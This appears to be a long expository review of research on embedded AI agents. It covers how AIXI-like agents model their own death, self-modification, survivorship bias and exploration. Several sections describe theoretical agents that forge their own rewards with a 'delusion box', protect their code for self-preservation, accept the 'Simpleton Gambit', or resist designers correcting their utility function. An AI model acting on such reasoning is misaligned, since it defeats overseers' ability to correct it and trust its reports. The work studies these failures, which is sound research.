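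Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes links agent and environment to some extent for every reference machine, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. They mainly use this result to explain cooperation. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The same link could let a machine learn about its own fragility by watching a similar machine break.

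Meulemans and colleagues put such agents inside their own hypothesis class by using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a universal mixture over machines that can consult the mixture's predictions. An oracle answers questions such as whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than p, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not fill in missing probability, so an agent that uses it can still expect its experience to end.

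This approach requires all agents that share an inductor to have the same prior, and it limits how many times an agent may consult the oracle per action. The agent therefore can't plan over an infinite horizon, but it can plan a growing number of steps ahead with shrinking errors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this is enough for its predictions and policy to converge in the sense their theory requires.

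A universe that produces actions can end with a missing action as well as a missing percept. AIXI cannot represent a missing action, because in its hypotheses only a percept can fail to arrive. Meulemans and colleagues suggest interpreting a missing action as the agent's death.

### Imagining an action after the anvil

These agents' planning can cancel that expectation of death. Meulemans and colleagues define the best response by replacing the agent's predictions of its own actions with the policy it is evaluating. When the agent considers a future action, it conditions on taking that action, as joint AIXI does, which rules out every universe in which it never takes the action.

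Suppose an agent can pull a rope that drops an anvil on its processor. It gives probability 0.9 to universes in which it sees the anvil start to fall and then never acts again, and 0.1 to universes in which it sees the same thing, survives, and earns a reward of 1 at every later step. If it leaves the rope alone, it expects a reward of 0.5 per step. Pulling the rope has a discounted average value of about 0.1, ignoring the reward on the first step.

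An agent that plans its next action after the pull considers only the universes in which it survives, because any action it imagines taking next occurs only in those. It estimates that pulling the rope is worth about 1, so it pulls. An agent that plans only one step relies on its self-model for everything after the pull, including the 0.9 probability that no action follows. It estimates that pulling is worth 0.1 and leaves the rope alone.

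The mistake depends on exactly when the deadly universes end. If they ended just before the percept instead of just after it, no imagined action could remove them, and both agents would value the pull at about 0.1. So the designer has to include the agent's death in its hypotheses and also check that the planning rule doesn't assume survival when predicting the agent's next action.

Meulemans and colleagues don't claim to cover this kind of damage. They set aside cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, as a magnet or an anvil would. Space-time embedded intelligence, an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, does allow the environment to change the agent.

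### Learning values from the past

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, takes a simpler approach. A machine with limited resources can't calculate what it would do with greater resources, so it can't use a full plan to judge whether an upgrade is worthwhile. Hibbard's agent learns the answer from experience. At time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and calculates how much discounted utility it has collected since then:

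$$v_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here u_j is the utility at step j. The denominator scales the finite sum up to what an endless run would give. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has received a utility of 0.5 at every step gets a value of 50 for each past step.

The agent adds these values to its observations and looks for the single program that best explains the expanded history, balancing fit against length. This program models both the agent and its environment. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Because the agent looks only one action ahead, it doesn't have to assume that it will still be choosing well, or working at all, later on.

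Hibbard argues that short programs will explain the agent's own improvements and those of other agents in the same way, so the agent can learn from what happens to others. By the same reasoning, it could learn from their accidents. If other machines' values collapsed after a certain kind of damage, a program with one rule for all machines would predict the same for the agent.

Using only the best program is risky, however. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent probability of receiving zero reward forever was enough to stop an agent from dropping an anvil. Hibbard's agent would ignore that possibility if only other programs predicted it. The best program can include random events, so the agent can still account for a risk that this program predicts.

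### Evidence about an anvil that has never fallen

Predicting its own actions does not by itself give an agent evidence about what an anvil would do to it. Rob B's point about halting programs applies here too, because a history is not evidence for one hypothesis over another that predicted it equally well. Adding the agent's actions to the data doesn't help if two hypotheses predicted those actions equally well and differ only in whether the agent keeps running after an anvil hits it.

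Predicting its own actions can, however, tell an agent which object in the world it is. Suppose the agent has a description of a particular processor and the program running on it. If it assumes that this processor produces its actions, it can predict each of its button presses with probability 0.9. If it assumes that the actions come from somewhere else, it can predict each press only with probability 0.5. After 20 correct predictions, the evidence favours the processor by about 127,000 to 1. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input rather than predicting them, so the same presses give AIXI no such evidence.

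That partly answers Bensinger's objection that AIXI cannot represent which physical thing it is. If the agent has also seen anvils stop other processors, a universe in which its own processor survives an anvil needs an exception for that processor, which makes that universe less probable. The agent could conclude this without anyone tampering with its processor, but it needs the evidence from the other machines. An agent that could predict all its own button presses, but had never seen anything break, would not have learned what an anvil does from those predictions.

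## What does an agent do when the world can rewrite its code?

An agent that predicts its own actions still has to work out which processor produces them. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring avoided this step by changing AIXI's formula so that, from the start, the agent treats its own code as a text in the environment. The environment can read that text in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), and can also change it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). Both papers appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011).

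### Planning with whatever code is there

The agent consists of code that sits in the environment and an executor outside the environment that runs it. The executor is an imaginary device that finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one. At each step, it runs the current code on the history, which produces an action and a proposal for the next code. The environment then returns an observation and the code that the executor will run next, which may differ from the proposal.

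AIXI's plan contains the best available action at every future step. Ring and Orseau's agent takes the maximum only over its present action a, whose value after a history h is

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{(o,c)}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',\,c(h')\big)\big]$$

Here ρ is the agent's belief about the environment, h′ is the history extended by one step, u is the utility of that history, and w is the weight on that step. The new term, c(h′), is the action that code c outputs if c is in place at that point. If the environment leaves the original code alone, c(h′) is the best action and the agent plans as AIXI does. If the environment has replaced the code with a program that always presses left, the agent's plan includes pressing left, but the agent still judges the results by its current utility function and beliefs.

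The new formula corrects the mistake AIXI made when it accepted 0.1 to let a magnet erase its record of the green lamp. Suppose the magnet instead changes the agent's code so that it ignores the lamp and presses left. The formula values the deal at 0.53 and refusing at 0.57, so the agent refuses. Unlike Self-AIXI, it doesn't need to have made such deals before. But the formula only lets the agent use knowledge that ρ already contains, so ρ must already give a high probability to the magnet having this effect.

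The executor remains outside the world, where nothing can damage it. If an anvil replaced the agent's code with nonsense, the executor would still run the nonsense. The agent can therefore represent death only as having its code replaced with a useless program.

### Agents that can forge their own observations

Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", a filter between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program through its actions. They compared five agents, which differ mainly in what they value.

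| Agent | What brings it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward in the latest percept | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
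| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as much of its hypothesis class as possible | Doesn't use it consistently, since forged observations teach it nothing about the world |
| Survival | Each step at which its code is still the original | Probably avoids it, unless the world punishes it for doing so |

Suppose the reinforcement learner assigns probability p to the box existing, and its average reward without using the box is r̄. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make p that high.

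They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments". Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. He proposes that utility should depend on the agent's learned model of the world and not directly on its observations. An agent that values the welfare of its dogs would then gain nothing from a forged picture of happy dogs. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but gives no proof for a broad class of agents.

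### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

Once the environment can rewrite the code, an agent with a delusion box has something to lose. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like the survival agent, under these conditions:

- The agent already knows its environment, and it has the same planning horizon as the survival agent.
- Its code can only ever be the original or a "simpleton" program, which always takes action 0, makes the box report a reward of 0, and keeps itself as the next code.
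- The agent can forge its reward while still receiving everything the real world sends, including the true reward.

The optimal agent sets its reward to 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton is running. The survival agent's utility is also 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so the two agents value the same futures equally and choose the same actions.

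Suppose such an agent controls a mining robot and plans 100 steps ahead. In its shelter, its code is safe and its forged rewards add up to 100. At the rock face, there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that falling debris will turn its code into the simpleton's, so it expects a total of only about 63. The true reward for mining makes no difference, because the agent can forge a reward of 1 anywhere, so it stays in the shelter.

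Ring and Orseau think that reinforcement learners in the real world could behave this way "under reasonable circumstances", and that a learning agent should approach the same behaviour in the limit, though they give no separate argument for the learning case. Their agent already knows which events would alter its code, so the result doesn't show how an agent would discover that anvils are dangerous.

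The goal-seeking agent can forge observations that show it has reached its goal, but doing so may hide dangers from it. It might therefore make itself safe first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then forge the observations. It might instead pursue its goal in reality if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar conflict, because looking at the world helps it avoid danger but also leads to prediction errors.

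The knowledge-seeking agent needs intact code to choose informative experiments, but intact code doesn't produce knowledge by itself. The agent therefore protects its code without becoming a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want to build.

### A survival agent that stops looking

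Even the survival agent benefits from exploring, because it can only plan around dangers it knows about. But Ring and Orseau argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 leaves the agent's code alone, while action 0 deletes the code for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again.

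If action 0 later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out. Suppose the action opens a hatch, and the heat behind it used to scramble the agent's code briefly. Engineers then remove the heat and put a backup power supply behind the hatch. The agent still keeps the hatch shut, so it may permanently lose its code in a power cut it could have survived. The argument uses a proof technique that Orseau had applied to AIXI, which can also stop exploring.

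### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper examines a bribe it calls the Simpleton Gambit. A trusted Nobel Prize-winning scientist offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong. For an agent, the operation means replacing its code with that of a simpleton that always takes action 0. If the offer is genuine, the environment reads the new code and gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

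Orseau and Ring argue that the reinforcement learner accepts the offer. By the same calculation as for the delusion box, it is sure to accept once the probability that the offer is genuine exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is its average reward per step. This threshold is two thirds for an agent averaging 0.5 and about 0.91 for one averaging 0.9.

This is consistent with the argument that a reinforcement learner protects its code, because the simpleton's reward differs between the two cases. In the survival argument the simpleton receives 0 forever, and in the gambit it receives 1. A reinforcement learner protects its code only while it needs that code to obtain reward. If damage left the delusion box stuck at 1, the agent would have no reason to avoid the damage.

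The goal-seeking agent accepts the operation if its goal seems unreachable any other way, and the knowledge-seeking agent accepts if only a simpleton would receive complex observations. The prediction-seeking agent accepts if it already knows the environment. If it is still learning, it is unclear whether it would accept, because it may come to predict well enough without the operation. Only the survival agent is certain to refuse, because it values only the preservation of its code.

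The gambit also undermines asymptotic optimality, a standard measure of success that compares a learner's choices with those of an agent that knows the environment and has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton on its first step, the informed agent with that history is a simpleton too. Both take action 0 forever, so the learner appears to make no mistakes. Orseau and Ring found no replacement measure that was free of problems.

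They then use an informal standard that holds the learner responsible for what it loses by modifying itself. By that standard, no reinforcement learner can be optimal in every environment, because a learner that always refuses the offer loses when it is genuine, and one that accepts may fall into a trap when it is not. The problem is the same as in Hutter's example of two worlds with opposite rewards, but here the irrevocable action is a change to the agent.

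### Which goals judge the future?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about agents that can change themselves. The paper counts accidents as self-modification too, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock that damages its computer. Its running example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score.

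Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Playing chess as well as it can is worth 60 to the agent. After the change, it would have no reason to choose good moves, and its play would be worth only 5 by the original utility function. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates value:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It values the change at 100 and types the command.
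- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later moves. It values both options at 60 and is indifferent.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and predicts the moves that its changed self would make. It values the change at 5 and leaves the command alone.

The ignorant and realistic calculations differ in a single superscript:

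$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\qquad Q^{\mathrm{re}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here π is the current policy, and π′ is the policy in place after action a. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic model are typically ignorant in this sense, so their theorem about ignorant agents gives a precise form of the anvil problem. If an action's only effect is to damage the agent's future policy, an ignorant agent is indifferent to it. Any small reward for the damage, such as the 0.1 in the magnet deal, is then enough to make the agent choose it.

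Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates how it will affect later behaviour and judges the consequences by its current utility function. They prove that if such a "realistic" agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by the original utility function. This is stronger than Hibbard's earlier proof that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, because it rules out harmful changes under every optimal policy.

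The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and the paper leaves learning these effects to future work. The theorem also assumes that percepts don't depend on the agent's changes to its own code. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, where the environment rewards the modification, so a realistic agent can still accept the gambit. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that the environment makes to the agent unprompted.

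A realistic agent that protects its goals will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. It may remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent forging its percepts, a problem that *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats separately.

### A robot that needs to edit itself

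In some situations, an agent does badly because it can't change its code. A 2014 example uses Botworld, a simulated grid of robots with programmable computers on board. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo if it can see that Rob is committed to doing the same. Omega checks this by inspecting the first eight registers of Rob's computer, which must contain a simple program that drops the cargo and then waits.

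Rob has five steps to move next to Omega, load the required program, let it run, pick up the $100 cargo and return home. A short handwritten program can do this, but AIXItl running on Rob's computer never can, however large it is or however many times it plays. Its output goes to the one register that controls the robot's movements, so it cannot change the registers that hold its own code and load the required program.

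One possible repair is to connect AIXItl's output to its code. AIXItl would then probably wreck itself before learning which changes were safe. The handwritten program avoids this because its author already knew the rules.

Another approach is to place AIXItl inside a larger program that saves a backup, runs whatever robot program AIXItl outputs, and then restores the backup. AIXItl would then choose programs as ordinary actions, without needing to understand that it was rewriting itself. This suggests that the failure comes from how AIXItl is connected to the robot and could be fixed with better connections. But AIXItl would still not understand what losing the backup would mean, and Omega might refuse to trade with a robot that kept a backup in the wrong register.

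In a second game, which requires no inspection of code, Rob and Omega each get 2 points if both cooperate. Rob can do a long calculation to find a way to exploit Omega and get 3 points while Omega gets none. But the calculation heats up Rob's computer, and a cautious Omega defects when it detects the heat, leaving each with 1 point. AIXItl can't earn the 2 points from this Omega, because it runs a vast number of programs before every action and can't choose to think less.

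### An agent made only of bits

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the executor in two stages. The first put both the agent's code and its memory in the environment, which could change either. A companion paper by Orseau and Ring, on memory alone, showed that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, some environments require truly random behaviour for optimal performance.

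An environment that contains the agent's code can also discriminate against a particular agent, giving it a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. Every reinforcement learner therefore does worse than some other agent in at least one such environment, even in the long run.

In the second stage, the environment itself runs the agent's code. The agent has no more computing power than the world provides, and anything that damages its computer also affects its thinking. The best agent is the initial program π₁, no longer than a fixed number of bits, with the highest value under

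$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and no maximum at any later step. The only choice is the designers' choice of π₁. After that, the world runs according to ρ, the designers' belief about how it works, and the utility function scores what happens.

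Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The designers fill in one square of cells, which is the agent. One pattern inside the square is its "heart", and utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. If the square has enough cells, the best one might have to detect gliders and learn to avoid them. The square need not contain any representation of the utility function.

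This definition handles death without a special symbol or a death-state, because a destroyed heart is just another arrangement of cells. But Wyeth and Hutter, who think well of reflective AIXI, are not convinced that this definition is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but doesn't consider it the basis of a solution for evolving, embedded agents.

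One difficulty is self-reference, which Orseau and Ring avoid in their formula by ranking whole programs from outside the world. A program inside the world may still have to reason about its own reasoning. In a follow-up announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a self-modifying agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. They showed that one naive way of reasoning about those versions lets the agent postpone an important task forever.

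Whether the best program avoids anvils depends on ρ. If the designers know that anvils crush computers, their ρ will favour programs that stay clear of them. If they don't, the best program may need to learn about anvils safely, and the formula doesn't show how to build one that can. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in.

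## Why does surviving a danger teach an agent that it was safe?

Designers who don't know what crushes computers can't rely on the agent to find out from feedback. To learn that way, the agent must change its beliefs or its policy after something bad happens to it, and it can't do so if it has died. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that a self-driving car can't compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely later.

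An agent in this position gradually loses whatever fear of the danger it started with. Each time it faces the danger and survives, it gets evidence of safety, and it can never learn from the evidence of danger because that evidence would be its own death.

### A hazard of one in a hundred

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to a safe world, where nothing can destroy it, and a risky world, where each step has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, whatever it does. The worlds are otherwise identical, so survival is the only evidence. Surviving a step has probability 1 in the safe world and 0.99 in the risky one, so each survived step multiplies the odds on the risky world by 0.99. After 100 steps, the odds have fallen from 1 to about 0.366, so the agent gives the risky world a probability of 0.366/1.366, or about 0.27.

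| Steps survived | Probability of the risky world | Agent's estimate of its risk at the next step | Share of agents in the risky world still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 37% |
| 250 | 0.075 | 0.075% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.0065 | 0.0065% | 0.7% |

In the risky world, the true risk at the next step is 1 per cent in every row. The agent can represent its own death, since it started with a correct description of the danger and gave that description a prior probability of one half. Its error comes entirely from the evidence it receives.

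Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any risky environment μ, they define a safe counterpart, μ_norm, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never lets the agent die. If a Bayesian agent's class contains both, its relative belief in them after t steps is

$$\frac{w_{\mu}(h_t)}{w_{\text{norm}}(h_t)}=\frac{w_{\mu}}{w_{\text{norm}}}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-L_{\mu}(h_{k-1}a_k)\big)$$

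where L_μ, the semimeasure loss, is the chance of death at each step. No factor in the product exceeds 1, so the ratio never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. The more danger the agent has been through, the surer it becomes that it is in the safe counterpart.

### Is this a mistake?

If 2,000 agents start with the 50:50 prior, half of them in each world, then after 100 steps all 1,000 agents in the safe world are alive, along with about 366 in the risky one. Every survivor gives the safe world a probability of 0.73, and 73 per cent of the survivors are in it. Their beliefs are calibrated, so an outsider who knew only that an agent had survived 100 steps could not improve on its estimate.

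If the 634 dead agents could update, they would all give the risky world a probability of 1. The average probability across the living and the dead would then still be 0.5, because Bayesian updating preserves that average. But all the agents that should have raised their probability of the risky world are dead and cannot update.

A Bayesian agent with the true hypothesis in its class can normally hope that more data will bring it closer to that hypothesis. In the risky world, more data takes it further away until it dies. This would count as a bias by Bensinger's test, under which a mistake is a bias if more data doesn't remove it. But an embedded agent with a perfect self-model would make the same update from the same prior and evidence, so the fault isn't peculiar to AIXI.

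The update can also change what an agent does. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 can earn 0.5 per step on a river bank or 0.6 per step crossing a bridge. The robot considers it equally likely that the bridge is harmless or that each crossing has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot before it collects the reward. Crossing at every step is worth about 0.45, so the robot stays on the bank. If engineers order it across 100 times and it survives, crossing is worth about 0.52, and it continues by choice. If the bridge is dangerous, the robot will last about another 100 crossings on average.

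Without those orders, survival would not have changed the robot's behaviour. A robot that refuses to cross the bridge gets no evidence about it, and as long as the hazard and the rewards stay the same, one that crosses and survives only becomes more willing to cross again.

### What happens in the limit

Martin and colleagues also proved two theorems about AIXI's long-run estimate of its chance of death. In a computable safe environment, the estimate correctly goes to zero. In a computable risky environment, it also goes to zero along the actions AIXI actually takes, "regardless of the true death-probability".

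The decline can be slow. Suppose the safe counterpart takes 100 bits to describe and predicts every percept with certainty. The bound that limited AIXI's errors in the copying world then allows AIXI to assign death a probability of 0.1 or more on up to 657 of the steps it survives.

The second theorem concerns what AIXI believes as time goes to infinity, but if the hazard never shrinks, the probability of surviving forever is zero. At 1 per cent per step, only about one agent in 23,000 survives even 1,000 steps. The proof starts by adding up AIXI's squared prediction errors, each weighted by the probability that the agent is alive to make it. With this hazard, the weights add up to only about 100, so the total would be finite even if AIXI never learned anything. Martin and colleagues then replace the true probabilities with those of the safe counterpart and show that the total is still finite,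 and this is the step that shows AIXI learns. The theorem therefore describes what AIXI would come to believe on a typical history in which it kept surviving.

Now suppose the hazard shrinks, with a chance of death of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Exactly half of all agents survive forever. The survivors' estimates of the risk go to zero, but so does the risk, so their estimates are right in the limit. The same is true of any endless series of risks that an agent has a positive chance of surviving, because those risks must add up to a finite total and so must go to zero. The agents with false confidence are therefore those that have survived for a long time but will not survive forever, like those in the bottom rows of the table.

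This reading of the theorem assumes that missing probability means death. If it measures ignorance instead, as Wyeth and Hutter suggest, the theorem shows only that AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop running out of predictions. The hazard example doesn't depend on either interpretation, because a designer can represent death as an explicit percept and the survivors' odds change in the same way.

### Living forever without being immortal

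AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive applies only to the path it is on. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so this environment and a counterpart where jumping is safe predict exactly the same percepts on the path it follows, and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will go on living while still believing that jumping would kill it. It would become sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

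This protection is less complete than the cliff example suggests, because one hypothesis can cover several dangers. Suppose a robot walks along an icy path and never goes near the cliff beside it. It gives equal probability to two worlds. In one it is unbreakable, and in the other each step on the ice has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it and going over the cliff is certain to destroy it. After surviving 500 steps on the ice, the robot has lowered its probability that the cliff is deadly from 0.5 to less than 0.01, though it has no direct evidence about the cliff.

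A third hypothesis, that the ice is harmless and the cliff is deadly, would preserve most of the agent's fear of the cliff. If all three hypotheses start with equal probability, the probability that the cliff is deadly falls only from 0.67 to 0.50. An agent can therefore keep fearing one danger after surviving another, provided that its prior gives significant weight to the possibility that they are unrelated.

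### The anthropic shadow

Martin and colleagues attribute AIXI's confidence to an "observation selection effect", in which AIXI experiences only histories where it remains alive. Researchers who study human extinction have debated whether the same effect distorts our view of natural disasters.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that surviving a danger makes it look safer than it was. The shadow is the part of history that nobody could observe, because the events in it would have left no observers. In their example, a supervolcano has a 0.5 chance of erupting in each million years, and humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving an eruption. Given that humans exist, the probability that an eruption happened in a particular period is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. They conclude that an estimate based on the historical record would be too low by a factor of 5.5. For events that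 nobody could survive, they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which warned that the Earth's long survival gives us "a false sense of security".

If this were right, the agent in the two-world example should stay at 50:50 however long it lives. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence. He considers a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only large fish is little evidence of how many small fish are in the pond, because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are there. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence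 that there are no small ones. Survival resembles the second net, because whether anyone is there to look at the record depends on how dangerous the world is.

The factor of 5.5 is wrong because it ignores the evidence that survival provides. Suppose a record of 22 periods contains two eruptions, neither of them fatal, which is a frequency of 1/11. Compare the hypotheses that the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 and that it is 1/11. If we take survival for granted, finding two eruptions favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1, since anyone who survived in a world with frequent eruptions would probably have seen unusually few of them. But humanity was about 79,000 times as likely to survive the 22 periods if the chance was 1/11. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by more than 5,000 to 1.

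Thomas describes the error as a kind of base-rate neglect. Once we know how many eruptions there were, he argues, the fact that none was fatal tells us nothing more about how often they happen. The general formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters actually agrees with him. If the disasters' frequency α and deadliness are both unknown, with uniform priors, then after k disasters in N periods the probability of each value of α is proportional to

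$$\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

which is the usual result for a coin that has landed heads k times in N tosses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a planet with no eruptions. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented her from existing, so she has no anthropic shadow, and she should clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same records should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that this relies on a disputed view about matching beliefs to known chances when the outcome affects how many people exist. AIXI's update doesn't depend on that dispute, because AIXI has no hypotheses about which observer it is.

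*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique, makes the same point with Russian roulette. A player who picks up one of two guns without knowing which, and survives, has reason to think it was the safer one. I find the critics convincing, at least where there is a single world and the prior includes both hypotheses. The agent is right to become more confident, though it may still be wrong about the world it is in.

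Selection does mislead when someone picks the sample after the deaths have happened. Thomas gives the example of ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet if a researcher went looking for centenarians, but it would be good evidence if the researcher had picked the same ten people at random in their youth. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that such problems arise for any set of things subject to uncertain selection, not only for observers.

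### Evidence that can replace a death

An agent that can't learn from its own death has to learn about the danger from something else, most directly from near misses. Suppose there have been ten eruptions in 100 generations, and people know from other sources that one eruption in ten ends all life. They can estimate the chance of an eruption at 10 per cent per generation and the chance of a fatal one at 1 per cent. Their long survival no longer pushes their estimate of a fatal eruption towards zero, because they have seen eruptions happen.

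Near misses are much less informative about how deadly the danger is. Ćirković and colleagues use a model that starts with a uniform prior over deadliness. After k survived disasters, the expected deadliness is 1/(k + 2), so it falls from 1/2 before any disaster to 1/12 after ten. An agent that has slipped on the ice ten times without breaking has learned that the ice is slippery, but it also has some reason to think that slipping is harmless.

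The agent also has to use the warnings it gets. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that predict the upcoming view from a car. Even shortly before a collision, with the conflict plainly visible, the models mostly predicted no collision. A planner that relies on such a model can't distinguish a dangerous manoeuvre from a cautious one. This error is worse than AIXI's because the evidence of danger was in the input.

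An agent can learn what near misses leave out by watching what happens to others, if it has grounds to think that it would break as they do. Suppose it watches ten similar machines for 100 steps each in the risky world. The chance that all ten survive is about 1 in 23,000, so the agent will almost certainly see at least one destroyed, and one is enough to rule out the safe world. But it has to choose the machines before it knows what happens to them, because studying only those that come back for maintenance would repeat the mistake with the centenarians.

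Training in repeated episodes works in a similar way, because a failure ends the episode but the learner continues. Even then, the learner can fail to learn from the failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines a method that learns which future situations tend to follow an action. When failures cut episodes short, the method overestimates how likely the agent is to reach its goal, because it learns the relative frequencies of the futures it observes but leaves out the probability lost to failure. Rescaling turns a risky environment into its safe counterpart in much the same way. Restoring the lost probability, using only a one-bit signal that a failure had occurred, improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks.

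An agent can use physical theory to anticipate dangers that neither it nor anything like it has experienced. Ćirković and colleagues observe that we couldn't work out the chance of a black hole destroying the Earth tomorrow from a complete history of the planet, but we can estimate it fairly reliably by surveying nearby stars. We can also learn how often stars explode by observing other galaxies. The Moon preserves impact craters better than the Earth does, although scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely.

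Tegmark and Bostrom used the dates at which planets form to estimate how often a cosmic event sterilises a planet. If such events were common, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. According to Thomas, this method, which excludes survival from the evidence, shows with 95 per cent confidence that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. He calculates that counting the 13.7 billion years since the big bang as time survived would give a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years.

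For AIXI, as in Wyeth's argument about tampering, a good physical theory makes safety the longer hypothesis, because the safe version of the theory must add a rule that the agent always escapes. If that rule takes ten bits to describe, the safe version starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 relative to the original. If the original gives a 1 per cent risk of death per step, the agent must survive about 690 steps before the two are equally probable. An agent in the risky world has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving long enough to be misled this badly, which matches the safe version's starting odds.

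An agent doesn't have to learn an aversion in its own lifetime if it inherits one. Fatal falls can leave a species with a fear of heights because the species outlives them and its surviving members pass the fear on. Similarly, a designer can learn from earlier robots that broke and build those lessons into a new robot's prior, like the built-in reflexes that Hutter thought an autonomous robot would need.

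Repeated survival can weaken even a strong prior belief that an action is dangerous. If a robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that an action has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it rather than being harmless, surviving the action ten times brings the odds to about even. A robot that obeys its aversion never tries the action, so it keeps the aversion whether or not the danger is real, like the survival agent that kept its hatch shut.

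## Does an agent that explores enough to learn everything destroy itself?

A designer who wants to guarantee that a robot will eventually do well has to make it try even the actions it expects to go badly, since one of them might bring the most reward. If some of those actions are fatal, this exploration may destroy the robot.

### Heaven or Hell

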